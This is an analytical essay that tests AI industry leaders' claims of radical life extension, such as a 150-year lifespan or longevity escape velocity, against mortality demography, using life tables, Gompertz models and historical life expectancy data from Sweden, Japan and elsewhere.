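# Testing claims of AI-driven radical life extension against mortality demography

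## The claims, and the measures needed to test them

Radical life extension means lengthening human life far beyond what ordinary medical progress has achieved. The idea is older than modern AI, and for a long time its advocates were mostly futurists and a few biologists of ageing. Since 2024, the heads of some of the largest AI companies have taken it up and made specific claims, such as a lifespan of 150 years or the end of disease within a decade. World life expectancy was 73.2 years in 2023 and is just over 80 in rich countries, according to Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*.

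Demography, the statistical study of populations, offers a way to test such numbers. Demographers can work out how far and how fast death rates would have to fall, and at which ages, for a given prediction to come true. They can then compare that with past changes, using records of deaths by age that go back more than a century in many countries. They can't use these records to determine whether an untried treatment would work. The comparison requires the exact wording of each prediction, because the predictions concern several different quantities, and a few measures that sound alike but differ a good deal.

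### Who claims what

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects humanity to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, when each calendar year of medical progress would add at least a year to the healthy life a person has left (Gefen, 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). His reason is AI, which he thinks will replace much of the slow laboratory work with computer searches through millions of molecules and simulations of biological processes. He accepts that people would still die from accidents, violence, disasters and infections, and that not everyone would look and feel 25. He has also said that research already adds about four months of life for every year lived, so a person uses up only eight months of future life in a year. Steele's figure for the present gain is lower, "a couple of months" of life expectancy per year.

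Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a claim about the level that lifespan will reach. The fullest version is in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what might follow the arrival of "powerful AI". He uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory experiments, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. He guesses that AI would multiply the rate of key discoveries by ten or more, so that in the five to ten years after such a system first exists, biology and medicine would make the progress that human researchers would otherwise have made in 50 to 100 years.

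Amodei's list of results includes a doubling of the human lifespan. He reasons that life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 in the twentieth century, so a twenty-first century compressed into a few years would double it again, to 150. He places escape velocity later than Kurzweil does. He suggests that once lifespan is 150, further advances might arrive soon enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though he adds that "there's certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

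People who quote the 150 figure tend to drop Amodei's hedges. He writes that his list is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly turn out wrong in its details. He accepts that slowing ageing is biologically unlike curing disease, but says he is relying on the long statistical trend anyway. In another note he warns that even if a doubling has happened within the five to ten years, it may be hard to know by then. The whole essay is also about a world in which things go right. Amodei (2026) later described it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed".

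In January 2025 Amodei put the argument more briefly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said that if AI can fit a century of biology into five to ten years, and if doubling the average life would otherwise have taken a century, then a doubling in five to ten years is "not at all crazy". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* also records his proviso, "if we really get this AI stuff right", and his point that drugs designed with AI must still pass clinical trials and regulatory approval. He has since told the American programme *60 Minutes* that AI might even double the human lifespan, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026).

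His statements from the second half of 2026 are mostly about diseases. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports his prediction on 23 September that AI could help to cure most diseases within five to ten years. He made this conditional on the use of AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). In November, he went further in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). He also promised an "age of miracles" if "we do this right". Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which refers to "potentially curing" such diseases.

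The wording and timing have changed since 2024. In the essay, Amodei thought it possible to cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult cancers would remain, and he listed heart disease among the ailments for which treatment would improve. The essay's five to ten years began with the arrival of powerful AI, whereas the video's "less than a decade" has no such starting condition. The quoted passage also contains no figure for lifespan.

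Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, has made the best-known claim about disease. In April 2025 an interviewer asked him whether AI could lead to the eradication of all diseases. He said this was within reach and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not" (Business Today, 2025). Part of his reasoning is that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average. He thinks AI may reduce the time to months or even weeks, CBS News reported. The stronger claim that Hassabis believes AI will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade is an interviewer's wording, from the introduction to an interview in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026).

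The largest number, about 1,400 more years of life for the average person, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumes it in a calculation and gives no date for it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks how much risk of catastrophe people alive today should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI far beyond human ability. The calculation uses life expectancies with and without superintelligence. Without it, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years, which is world life expectancy (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, he supposes, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, which is about 0.05% to 0.08% a year and comes mostly from external causes such as accidents. At a constant 0.07% a year, the average person would have 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly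 1,400, years to live.

Bostrom regards this as conservative, because superintelligence might also reduce accidents and suicides. By his numbers, launching it immediately lengthens the average remaining life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. He also considers a gain of only 20 years, for the case where the underlying processes of ageing stay unsolved. If quality of life doesn't change, his formula then gives a break-even risk of about 33%.

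Some statements from the industry are too vague to sort in this way. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that AI could eventually make death a choice. Because "eventually" sets no date, demographers cannot check the claim.

### Reading a life table

A life table is the demographer's basic tool. It starts from the death rate at each age, the risk of dying per year at that age (statisticians call it the hazard). Everything else in the table is calculated from those rates.

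In adults the death rate climbs with age in a remarkably regular way. Benjamin Gompertz, a British actuary, described the pattern in 1825: each extra year of age multiplies the death rate by about the same factor. In modern populations the increase is around 10% per year of age, so the rate doubles about every seven years. Demographers call the pace of this increase the Gompertz slope and write it as b. The table below describes an invented population that obeys the rule exactly, with

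death rate at age x = 0.0000114 × exp(0.1x).

Here b is 0.1, and 0.0000114 is the death rate at birth.

| Age | Death rate per year | Still alive, of 100,000 born | Remaining life expectancy, in years | Average age at death of those still alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 0.008% | 99,900 | 65.1 | 85.1 |
| 40 | 0.06% | 99,400 | 45.4 | 85.4 |
| 60 | 0.46% | 95,500 | 26.7 | 86.7 |
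| 70 | 1.25% | 88,300 | 18.4 | 88.4 |
| 80 | 3.4% | 71,200 | 11.4 | 91.4 |
| 90 | 9.2% | 39,700 | 6.3 | 96.3 |
| 100 | 25% | 8,100 | 3.0 | 103.0 |
| 110 | 68% | 110 | 1.3 | 111.3 |

The third column, drawn as a graph, is the survival curve. It stays almost flat until about age 60, then drops steeply. Life expectancy at birth is the total number of years that the 100,000 people live, divided by 100,000, which here is 85. Remaining life expectancy at a given age is the average number of further years lived by the people who reach that age.

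Remaining life expectancy is higher than life expectancy at birth minus current age, because life expectancy at birth also counts people who die before reaching that age. For an 80-year-old, the table gives 11.4 years, while subtraction gives five. Bostrom's 40 years comes from this kind of subtraction. Steele does a similar sum for a 30-year-old, gets a bit over 40 years, and points out that the true figure is higher.

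The invented population has almost no infant deaths and few fatal accidents, so its 20-year-olds die at a rate of 0.008% a year, compared with Bostrom's 0.05% to 0.08%. This difference hardly matters for most questions about life extension, because the great majority of deaths come after 60, but it matters a lot if ageing disappears. If everyone kept the model's death rate for age 20, life expectancy would be nearly 12,000 years. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is lower because real young people die more often in accidents such as car crashes.

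Maximum lifespan, the greatest age that anyone reaches, tends to be higher in larger groups, unlike average lifespan. In a group of 100,000 people with these death rates, the oldest would probably die at about 115. In a group of ten million with the same rates, the oldest would reach about 119, because more people have a chance at the record. The average can also change while the maximum stays the same, as when a country prevents infant deaths. Amodei uses both measures to argue for a doubling. He extrapolates from life expectancy, which is an average, and supports the extrapolation with drugs that raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25% to 50%.

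### This year's death rates, and the lives people go on to have

The life expectancy that newspapers print is period life expectancy. Statisticians calculate it by taking the death rates at every age in a single calendar year and working out how long people would live on average if those rates never changed. But death rates do change, and someone born this year who lives to 80 will face the death rates of the 2100s at that age. Cohort life expectancy is the average for people born in one year, based on the death rates they actually face over their lives, so nobody knows it for certain until the whole group has died.

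Period and cohort life expectancy can differ widely. Suppose that everyone in the invented population starts a treatment tomorrow that halves the pace of ageing but reverses none of the ageing that has already happened. After ten years, each person has aged by five. People of 70, who were 60 at the start, now have the death rate of a 65-year-old, 0.76% instead of 1.25%. Every other adult also has the death rate of someone five years younger. Period life expectancy, the published figure, is therefore about 90 in that year, only five years higher than before the treatment. Yet babies born on the day the treatment began will live to about 156 on average if it keeps working, which is close to double the previous lifespan.

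Amodei's note about not knowing allows for this situation. If the treatment could also reverse ageing and return old people to a youthful death rate, as Bostrom supposes, period life expectancy would jump as soon as people took it. So a lifespan of 150 "in five to ten years" could mean either that treatments exist by then which will eventually let people live to 150, or that period life expectancy has reached 150 by then. On the second reading, period life expectancy would have to rise from Amodei's starting figure of 75 by between 7.5 and 15 years per calendar year.

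The disease claims imply another kind of change to the table. Curing a disease removes its share of the death rate at each age and leaves the other causes in place. How many years this adds depends on what people die of instead, and on whether "all diseases" includes the ageing that makes most of them more common, which is unclear from Hassabis's short answer.

### A year per year, and getting no closer to death

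Steele defines longevity escape velocity as a time when life expectancy is "climbing by more than one year per year", and takes this to mean that "your funeral is receding faster than you are chasing it". Most popular accounts link the two claims in the same way, but either can be true without the other.

In a hypothetical poor country, 20 of every 100 newborns die almost at once, and the other 80 face the death rates in the table. Life expectancy at birth is 80% of 85, or 68 years. If better midwifery and vaccines then save 1.2 more of every 100 newborns each year than the year before, life expectancy at birth rises by a full year per year for more than sixteen years, until it reaches 85. A 60-year-old in that country gains nothing. She has 26.7 years left on average at the start and, if she is alive ten years later, 18.4.

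In Bostrom's scenario, by contrast, life expectancy stops rising at 1,400 years, once everyone's death rate is 0.07% a year. But remaining life expectancy doesn't fall as people age, so a person of 20 and a person of 520 can both expect to live another 1,400 years.

Escape velocity is worth testing in the sense that matters to people now alive, which is whether their own remaining life expectancy still shrinks as they age. This is close to what the biologist of ageing Aubrey de Grey called "actuarial escape velocity". Even without medical progress, remaining life expectancy shrinks by less than a year per year. In the table, it falls by 8.3 years between ages 60 and 70, about ten months per year, and by only about five years between 80 and 90. Kurzweil's calculation, in which a person loses twelve months each year and gains four back, leaves this out.

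The two statements coincide in one case. If the death rate at every adult age fell by about 10% each calendar year, then by the time an 80-year-old turned 81, the death rate at 81 would have fallen to the previous year's rate at 80. Life expectancy would rise by a year per year, and remaining life expectancy would hold steady for everyone. How long people could expect to live would still depend greatly on their age when escape velocity began. An 80-year-old would face a death rate of 3.4% every year, and half of such people would be dead within about 20 years. A 60-year-old, whose death rate would stay at 0.46%, could expect more than two centuries of further life.

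### Two meanings of "radical"

In discussions of AI, radical life extension usually means gains on the scale of Amodei's 150 years or Kurzweil's extra year for every year lived. Demographers often mean much less. S. Jay Olshansky, an American researcher on ageing and longevity, uses the phrase for a rise in life expectancy at birth of at least 0.3 years per calendar year.

At a steady gain of 0.3 years per year, life expectancy would take about 217 years to rise from 85 to 150. At one year per year, it would take 65 years. Kurzweil's figure for the current gain, four months per year, is about 0.33 years per year. If he means life expectancy at birth, his figure implies that radical life extension in Olshansky's sense is already under way. Evidence against a rise of 0.3 years per year is also evidence against any faster rise over the same period, but evidence for it would give the AI claims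 almost no support.

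## What death rates must do for life expectancy to rise a year per year

In countries where people already live long, death rates at all ages must fall by about 10% a year for life expectancy to rise by a year every year. At that pace, death rates halve roughly every seven years. Calculations from real countries' life tables and from the Gompertz rule agree closely on this figure. In Sweden in 1903, a decline less than half as fast would have been enough.

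### What a small fall in death rates is worth

Saving a child adds more years of life than saving an old person, but far fewer children die. The demographer James Vaupel compared the two effects in *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy* (1985), using Swedish death rates from 1982. Of 100,000 women with those death rates, 13 would die at age 10, each losing about 69.5 years, or just over 900 years in total. More than 3,600 would die at age 80, each losing 7.7 years, or 28,000 in total. A 1% cut in the death rate at 80 therefore saves about thirty times as many years as a 1% cut at 10. A 1% cut limited to one ten-year span would add the most to women's life expectancy between ages 74 and 84.

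Demographers add up the years lost to deaths at every age and divide by the number of people born. The result, called life disparity or e-dagger, is the average number of years lost at death. It is 10 years in the invented population with a life expectancy of 85. A 1% fall in all death rates spares one death in every hundred at each age, and each person spared gains those 10 years on average. Life expectancy therefore rises by 1% of 10 years, or 0.1 years.

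The demographer Nathan Keyfitz worked out this relationship for death rates that fall by the same percentage at every age. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2003), in *Decomposing Change in Life Expectancy*, extended it to the usual case, in which some ages improve faster than others:

yearly gain in life expectancy = average rate of mortality improvement × life disparity + age-pattern term.

The average weights each age by its share of deaths. The age-pattern term is the covariance between the rate of improvement at each age and the remaining life expectancy at that age. It is positive if death rates fall fastest at the ages when people have the most life left, and zero if they fall at the same rate at every age. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's figures for Sweden show how the terms combine.

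| Sweden | 1903 | 1953 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 53.4 | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| Average rate of mortality improvement | 1.85% | 2.08% | 1.59% |
| Life disparity, in years | 22.4 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Improvement × life disparity, in years | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Age-pattern term, in years | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Yearly gain in life expectancy, in years | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

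Death rates fell slightly faster around 1953 than around 1903, yet life expectancy rose much more slowly because life disparity had almost halved. If we leave out the small age-pattern term, death rates would have had to fall by 4.5% a year in 1903 and 10% a year in 1998 for life expectancy to rise a year per year. The actual fall in 1998 was about a sixth of the required rate.

The result is similar with recent figures. Sauerberg (2026), in *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change*, calculated that life disparity in 27 countries in 2019 ranged from 9.1 years in Switzerland to 11.9 in Lithuania and the United States. A 10% fall in all death rates adds about 0.97 years to life expectancy in Japan and 1.19 years in the United States, where more people die young or in middle age. A one-year gain therefore requires death rates to fall by about 10% in Japan and 8% in the United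 States.

Countries with higher death rates also gain more life expectancy from the same percentage fall in those rates. Life expectancy in Lithuania rose by 3.7 years between 2009 and 2019. Sauerberg calculates that the same percentage falls in death rates at each age would have added only 2.1 years in Sweden. A fast rise in a country with high death rates is therefore weak evidence that the countries with the highest life expectancy could match it.

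In a rich country, the age-pattern term could do little to make up the difference, even if medicine concentrated on people with decades left to live. In the invented population, people who reach 60 die at 86.7 on average. So if nobody died before 60, life expectancy would be 86.7, only 1.7 years higher than it is. A rise of a year per year would use up that gain in less than two years.

### When the curve moves as fast as people age

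The Gompertz rule leads to the same 10%. If all death rates fall at a rate of r per year, then the death rate at age x after t years is

0.0000114 × exp(0.1x − rt) = 0.0000114 × exp(0.1 × (x − 10rt)).

The right-hand side is today's death rate at an age 10rt years younger. Suppose r is 2%. Ten years from now, 60-year-olds would have the death rate that 58-year-olds have today, and every other age would have moved by the same two years. Demographers call this a mortality shift. In general, the curve moves by r/b years per calendar year, where b is the Gompertz slope, and life expectancy rises at almost exactly that pace. For a year per year, r has to equal b, which is about 10%. (Strictly, this is a continuous rate. A single cut made once a year would have to be 9.5%.)

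The two derivations agree because life disparity in a Gompertz population is almost exactly 1/b. Vaupel and Canudas Romo checked this with Swedish data for 2000, in which 1/b was 10.1 years and life disparity after age 30 was 10.0 years.

At that pace, a person's own risk of death stops rising with age. With slower progress, it still rises, but less steeply. Missov and Lenart (2011), in *Linking period and cohort life-expectancy linear increases in Gompertz proportional hazards models*, showed that when death rates fall steadily at rate r, the death rate people face over their lives rises at rate b − r. The table below applies this to the invented population, assuming that the fall begins now and never stops.

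| Yearly fall in all death rates | Yearly rise in period life expectancy | Average life of a newborn | Average further life at 60 | Average further life at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85 | 27 | 11 |
| 2% | 0.2 years | 104 | 31 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.5 years | 156 | 42 | 15 |
| 8% | 0.8 years | 345 | 70 | 20 |
| 9% | 0.9 years | 621 | 97 | 24 |
| 10% | 1 year | 88,000 | 217 | 29 |

Most of the gain in life expectancy comes from the last few percentage points of annual decline in death rates. A 60-year-old gains four years if death rates fall by 2% a year for life, and 15 years if they fall by 5% a year. Increasing the annual fall from 9% to 10% adds 120 years. The figure of 88,000 years for a newborn is absurd. It arises because the calculation holds the model's tiny death rate for babies constant and leaves out accidents.

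For today's newborns to live to 150 on average, death rates would have to fall by just under 5% a year for a century and a half, about half the pace needed for escape velocity. To raise period life expectancy to 150 within ten years, the stronger reading of Amodei's prediction, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 48% a year. Doing it in five years would require a fall of 73% a year.

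At escape velocity, a person's average remaining life in years is 1 divided by their present annual death rate. That is about 1,600 years at age 40, 217 at 60, 80 at 70 and 29 at 80. The chance of living to 150 would be 93% at age 40, 66% at 60, 37% at 70 and 9% at 80.

### De Grey's condition

Aubrey de Grey (2004) named this condition "actuarial escape velocity" in *Escape Velocity*, an essay for the journal *PLOS Biology*. He defined it as the rate of fall in death rates that offsets their rise from one age to the next, and put it at "only about 10% per year". He complained that economists who wrote about longer lives had not considered the effects of death rates falling by more than 2% a year. He compared a person growing old to someone who has jumped off a cliff with a jet pack, which delays the landing if it is weak and lifts the jumper away from the ground if it is strong enough.

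In the same essay, de Grey wrote that if death rates at all ages fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. He reasoned that people who get the treatments just in time would spend many years frail and at high risk, while slightly younger people would never become frail. People still repeat the remark, usually without the condition about death rates.

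This can be tested on the invented population, with a million births a year. If death rates fall by 9.5% a year, the pace that keeps each person's risk constant as they age, the oldest person alive at the start who would reach 150 is about 99, and the oldest who would reach 1,000 is about 72. The gap is 27 years, several times de Grey's figure. If death rates fall by 10% a year, the ages are about 100 and 87, a gap of 13 years. At 11% a year, they are 103 and 98, a gap of five years.

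The answer changes so much because each person's risk shrinks over time if death rates fall slightly faster than the threshold. Anyone who survives the first century is then past most of their lifetime risk. De Grey's figure of five to ten years is about right if death rates fall by between 10% and 11% a year, but far too low if they fall only just fast enough to keep up with ageing. In every version, progress has to continue at this pace for more than 900 years.

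### Why the gains usually fade

Progress against the diseases of one age range adds less and less to life expectancy, even if it continues at the same pace. In an example from Sauerberg, German death rates between ages 50 and 80 fall by 5% a year from their 2019 level, while those at other ages stay the same. Life expectancy rises by 0.28 years in the first year, 0.20 in the tenth, 0.13 in the twentieth and 0.08 in the thirtieth. After 30 years, death rates between 50 and 80 are 21% of their 2019 level, but life expectancy has risen only from 81.1 to 86.2 years.

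Cutting death rates only between ages 50 and 80 can raise life expectancy only so far. As fewer people die at those ages, each further 5% cut in death rates prevents fewer deaths, and the people saved still die in their eighties and nineties at the old rates. In the invented population, life expectancy would be 90.6 years if nobody died between 50 and 80, which is the most that progress at those ages alone could achieve.

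If all death rates fell by 5% a year, life expectancy would keep rising by about half a year every year. Over three decades, the gain would be about 15 years, three times as much as in Sauerberg's example. Life disparity explains the difference. Preventing deaths at younger ages makes lifespans more equal, which reduces life disparity and therefore the gain from further progress. Preventing deaths at old ages makes lifespans more unequal, because a few people live much longer than the rest. Aburto, Alvarez and colleagues (2019), in *The threshold age of Keyfitz' entropy*, discuss the age that separates the two effects, which lies just below life expectancy in modern populations. When death rates fall equally at all ages in a Gompertz population, the two effects cancel out, so life disparity stays near 10 years. In Sauerberg's example, nearly all the progress occurs below the threshold age.

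Vaupel tested how much gains in life expectancy depend on the oldest ages by projecting death rates 300 years ahead. When death rates fell 1% a year at all ages, life expectancy rose by about 12.5 years per century with a Gompertz slope of 0.08, and by 8.4 years with a slope of 0.12. When death rates after 85 did not improve, life expectancy began to level off, though well above 85. In the invented population, where the slope is 0.1, preventing every death before 85 would raise life expectancy to 93.6.

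A steady gain therefore depends on treatments that work at ever higher ages. Missov and Lenart showed that the age at which falling death rates save the most years rises as fast as life expectancy. In the invented population, that age is about 85 now and would be about 150 after 65 years at escape velocity, so most of the saved years would then come from treating people older than anyone has ever been.

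### A later start, slower ageing, a reset or a flat line

A 10% annual fall specifies how fast death rates drop, but not what changes in the body. Several different changes to the death-rate curve could let people live to 150, and they differ in who benefits and when.

Life expectancy would rise by about 65 years if each death rate shifted to an age 65 years older. The death rate at every age would have to fall by a factor of about 665, because exp(0.1 × 65) ≈ 665. An 80-year-old would have the death rate that the model now gives a 15-year-old, and a 150-year-old would have that of an 85-year-old. Death rates would still double with every seven years of age, and ages at death would be as close together as they are today.

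Slower ageing from birth would raise the average life as much as the shift if the slope dropped from 0.1 to about 0.052, so that the death rate doubled every 13 years rather than every seven. Ages at death would vary much more than after the shift, with a life disparity of about 19 years. Of 100,000 people, the oldest would probably die at about 208, compared with 180 after the shift.

Slowing ageing can greatly raise life expectancy because its effect compounds over a whole life. Goldstein and Cassidy (2010), in *How slowing senescence changes life expectancy*, compared slower ageing with lower death rates using data on Swedish women in 2007, who at age 30 had 53.5 years left on average. Cutting all death rates by 20% would raise this to 55.4 years, while slowing ageing after 30 by 20% would raise it to 64.3. They estimate that slowing ageing by a given percentage now adds nearly ten times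 as many years as cutting death rates by the same percentage, up from two to three times in the nineteenth century. They point out that this comparison does not establish which is harder to achieve.

People who are already old gain much less from slower ageing. If the slope halves only from age 60, a 60-year-old gains about 15 years, and life expectancy at birth rises by 14 because some people die before they reach 60. A single treatment that resets a 60-year-old's risk to that of a 40-year-old, after which ageing continues at its normal speed, adds about 19 years for that person and 18 at birth. The reset gives a lower death rate at first, 0.46% at age 80 compared with 1.25% for someone whose ageing has slowed. By 100, both rates are 3.4%, and after that the person with slower ageing has the lower rate.

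| Change | Death rate at 80 | Death rate at 100 | Average age at death of those who reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 25% | 87 |
| All death rates halved from 60 | 1.7% | 13% | 93 |
| Slope halved from 60 | 1.25% | 3.4% | 102 |
| One reset at 60, to the risk at 40 | 0.46% | 3.4% | 105 |
| 65-year shift | 0.005% | 0.04% | 150 |
| Slope of 0.052 from birth | 0.08% | 0.2% | 150 |
| Risk frozen from 60 | 0.46% | 0.46% | 277 |

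De Grey's case for escape velocity depends on repeated resets. He argued that even a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first people treated another 20 years, during which researchers could develop the next generation of treatments. In the invented population, a reset from 60 to 40 every 20 years would keep a person's annual death rate between 0.06% and 0.46%, and people would live about 500 more years on average. A single reset adds 19 years, so nearly all of those 500 years depend on later treatments arriving on time and working as well as the first.

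The same is true of Bostrom's 1,400 years. Other constant death rates within his range for healthy young adults give from 1,250 to 2,000 years. The assumption that the rate never rises matters far more. In the invented population, a person whom doctors restored once to the condition of a 20-year-old would live another 65 years on average if they then aged normally. If the death rate started at Bostrom's 0.07% and climbed at a tenth of the present slope, the average would be about 230 years. Even at a hundredth of the present slope, it would be about 750 years, roughly half his figure. Reaching 1,400 years requires rejuvenation so complete that people are no more likely to die after centuries of life than they were at the start.

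### Deaths that have nothing to do with ageing

The Gompertz rule leaves out deaths that are about as likely at 30 as at 70, such as those from some accidents and infections. In 1860, the actuary William Makeham added a constant to the death rate at every age to account for them. *A new parametric model to assess delay and compression of mortality* (De Beer and Janssen, 2016) calls this constant background mortality.

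Suppose the background death rate stays at 0.05% a year, the lower end of Bostrom's range for young adults. Life expectancy in the invented population drops from 85 to 83. Shifting the ageing part of the death rate by 65 years then raises life expectancy to about 144 rather than 150, and reaching 150 takes a shift of 71 years. Background deaths are therefore a minor obstacle to doubling the lifespan.

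Deaths from causes other than ageing matter much more once ageing stops. If the risk of death is frozen at its level at age 40, including them cuts average remaining life from 1,600 years to about 890. If it is frozen at its level at 60, the drop is from 217 years to 196, and at 80 there is hardly any change. For a newborn, the figure falls from 88,000 years to less than 2,000. Claims about lives of a thousand years or more therefore depend partly on assumptions about road safety, violence and epidemics.

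### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the curve moves without changing shape, which is roughly what has happened in recent decades. According to *Decomposing changes in life expectancy* (Bergeron Boucher, Ebeling and Canudas Romo, 2015), a shift best describes how mortality changed in most developed countries in the second half of the twentieth century. Before that, the main change was mortality compression, the crowding of deaths into a narrower range of ages. De Beer and Janssen found that the shift to later ages accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in life expectancy in Japan, France, the United States and Denmark between 1950 and 2010. Most of the rest came from fewer deaths among the young.

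There is much less sign that ageing itself has slowed. *The Rhythm of Aging* (2025) compares the slope after age 80 for people born in different years. Once the analysis allows for events that affected everyone alive at the time, the slope looks stable within each country, though it may differ slightly between countries. Past gains are therefore a guide to how fast the curve can shift, but they include no example of the gentler slope that would take newborns to 150.

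The shift is not exactly uniform across ages, however. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026) reports that in Denmark, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, and England and Wales, the ages at which death rates start to level off have risen faster than the most common age at death. De Beer and Janssen note that the Gompertz curve also tends to give death rates that are too low for young adults and too high for the very old. As a result, the model somewhat underestimates how long people who are already past 90 or so will live.

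Death rates may fall less at high ages, which is a more serious problem for forecasts of rapid gains. *Compensation Effect of Mortality as a Challenge to Life Extension* (2023) describes a pattern in which populations with lower death rates early in adult life have steeper slopes, so their death rates converge with those of other populations at advanced ages. If the slope in the invented population rose to 0.11 while the death rate at 95 stayed the same, the death rate would fall by 42% at age 40 and by 14% at 80. Life expectancy would rise by only 1.8 years, compared with 5.5 years if the death rate fell by 42% at every age.

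The people medicine saves may also be frailer than average. Vaupel gives the example of 50-year-olds who survive a heart attack but face five times the normal risk of death for the rest of their lives. They would have 18 years left on average, compared with 30.7 for others their age. He also calculated the effect of large differences in frailty across the Swedish population. At the high end of the estimates he considered plausible, preventing a given share of deaths adds almost 30% fewer years. To gain a year per year, doctors would then have to prevent about 14% of deaths at each age rather than 10%, and a further 14% the next year.

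De Grey objects to using the slope to measure ageing in people who have had such treatments. Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey On Gompertz Slopes* quotes his argument that the practice depends on a pattern across natural species, in which the time it takes the death rate to double is about a tenth of life expectancy. He sees no reason why this should hold for people who receive future medical care. Figures for the invented population support his argument. Its doubling time is about a twelfth of life expectancy today, and would be about an eleventh if slower ageing raised life expectancy to 150. If a 65-year shift produced the same life expectancy, the doubling time would be less than a twentieth of it, because death rates would still double every seven years.

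## How fast life expectancy has risen, and at which ages lives were saved

Record life expectancy, the highest national figure in a given year, has risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that it had climbed by three months a year for 160 years. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, extended the series to 2016, when the record was just over 87 years for Japanese women, up from 46 for Swedish women in 1840. Before 1840, life expectancy was generally below 40 everywhere.

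Japanese women had the highest life expectancy of any country in 2025, at 87.33 years, for the 41st year running, according to The Star's *Women top last year’s global life expectancy rankings* (2026). South Korean women are second, at 86.6. Sweden ranks first for men, at 82.52. Life expectancy is higher in the territory of Hong Kong than in any of these countries, at 88.41 for women and 82.77 for men in 2024, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024*.

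Record life expectancy has risen more slowly since 2000, when Japanese women's life expectancy was 84.60 years. They have gained 2.7 years in the 25 years since, or 1.1 per decade. At the old pace, their life expectancy would now be close to 91. COVID-19 accounts for part of the shortfall. Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* mentions declines in 2021 and 2022, and women have not regained their 2020 peak of 87.71. But even between 2000 and 2020, the gain was only 1.6 years per decade.

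Life expectancy in the United States has lately risen much faster, from a lower level. It rose by 0.9 years in 2023, to 78.4 (Tsai 2024, *New Reports Confirm U.S. Life Expectancy Increased while Drug Overdose Deaths Decreased*), and then to a record 79.0 in 2024 (CDC 2026, *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline*). The death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025 (Tsai 2026, *Provisional Data*). Adjusted for age, it has dropped by nearly 5% a year for three years. Much of this improvement is recovery from the pandemic and from a wave of drug overdoses, so it is a poor guide to future trends.

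### A year per year, in Japan after the war

Life expectancy has risen by more than a year per calendar year before, in a country as large as Japan. According to the complete life tables of Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, life expectancy rose from 53.96 years in 1947 to 67.75 in 1955 for women, and from 50.06 to 63.60 for men, a gain of about 1.7 years per calendar year for both sexes. Women's gains averaged more than a year per calendar year from 1947 to 1965. Recovery from the war can explain only part of this, because women's life expectancy in 1947 was already four years higher than in 1935–36.

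Older people gained far less. Remaining life expectancy at 65 rose by 1.9 years for women, from 12.2 to 14.1, and by 1.7 for men. A woman of 65 in 1947 had about 12 years left on average. If she was still alive in 1955, aged 73, she had about nine, even though she had lived through one of the fastest rises in life expectancy on record.

Demographer Eduardo Arriaga's 1984 method calculates how much each age group contributed to a change in life expectancy. A lower death rate in one age group adds to life expectancy in two ways. People who would have died at those ages live through more of the years in that group. More of them also reach the next group, and then live on at the death rates that apply there. Song and Lim (2025), in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Life Expectancy in South Korea, 2019–2022*, call the first a direct effect and the second an indirect effect, and include an interaction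 term because death rates at later ages have also changed.

Zheng, Chang and Yip (2019), in *Understanding the Increase in Life Expectancy in Hong Kong*, write out the full formula. Added up from any age to the end of life, it reduces to something much simpler:

years contributed by ages x and over = share of newborns who reach x in the first table × rise in remaining life expectancy at x.

Four-fifths of the rise in Japanese women's life expectancy came from lower mortality under age 40. In the 1947 table, 49.1% of women reached 65. Multiplying that share by the 1.91 years gained in remaining life expectancy at 65 gives 0.9 years from ages 65 and over. The same calculation for ages 40 and over, 70.9% of 3.95 years, gives 2.8 years, so ages 40 to 64 contributed 1.9. By the same method, ages 15 to 39 contributed 4.0 years and children under 15 contributed 6.9.

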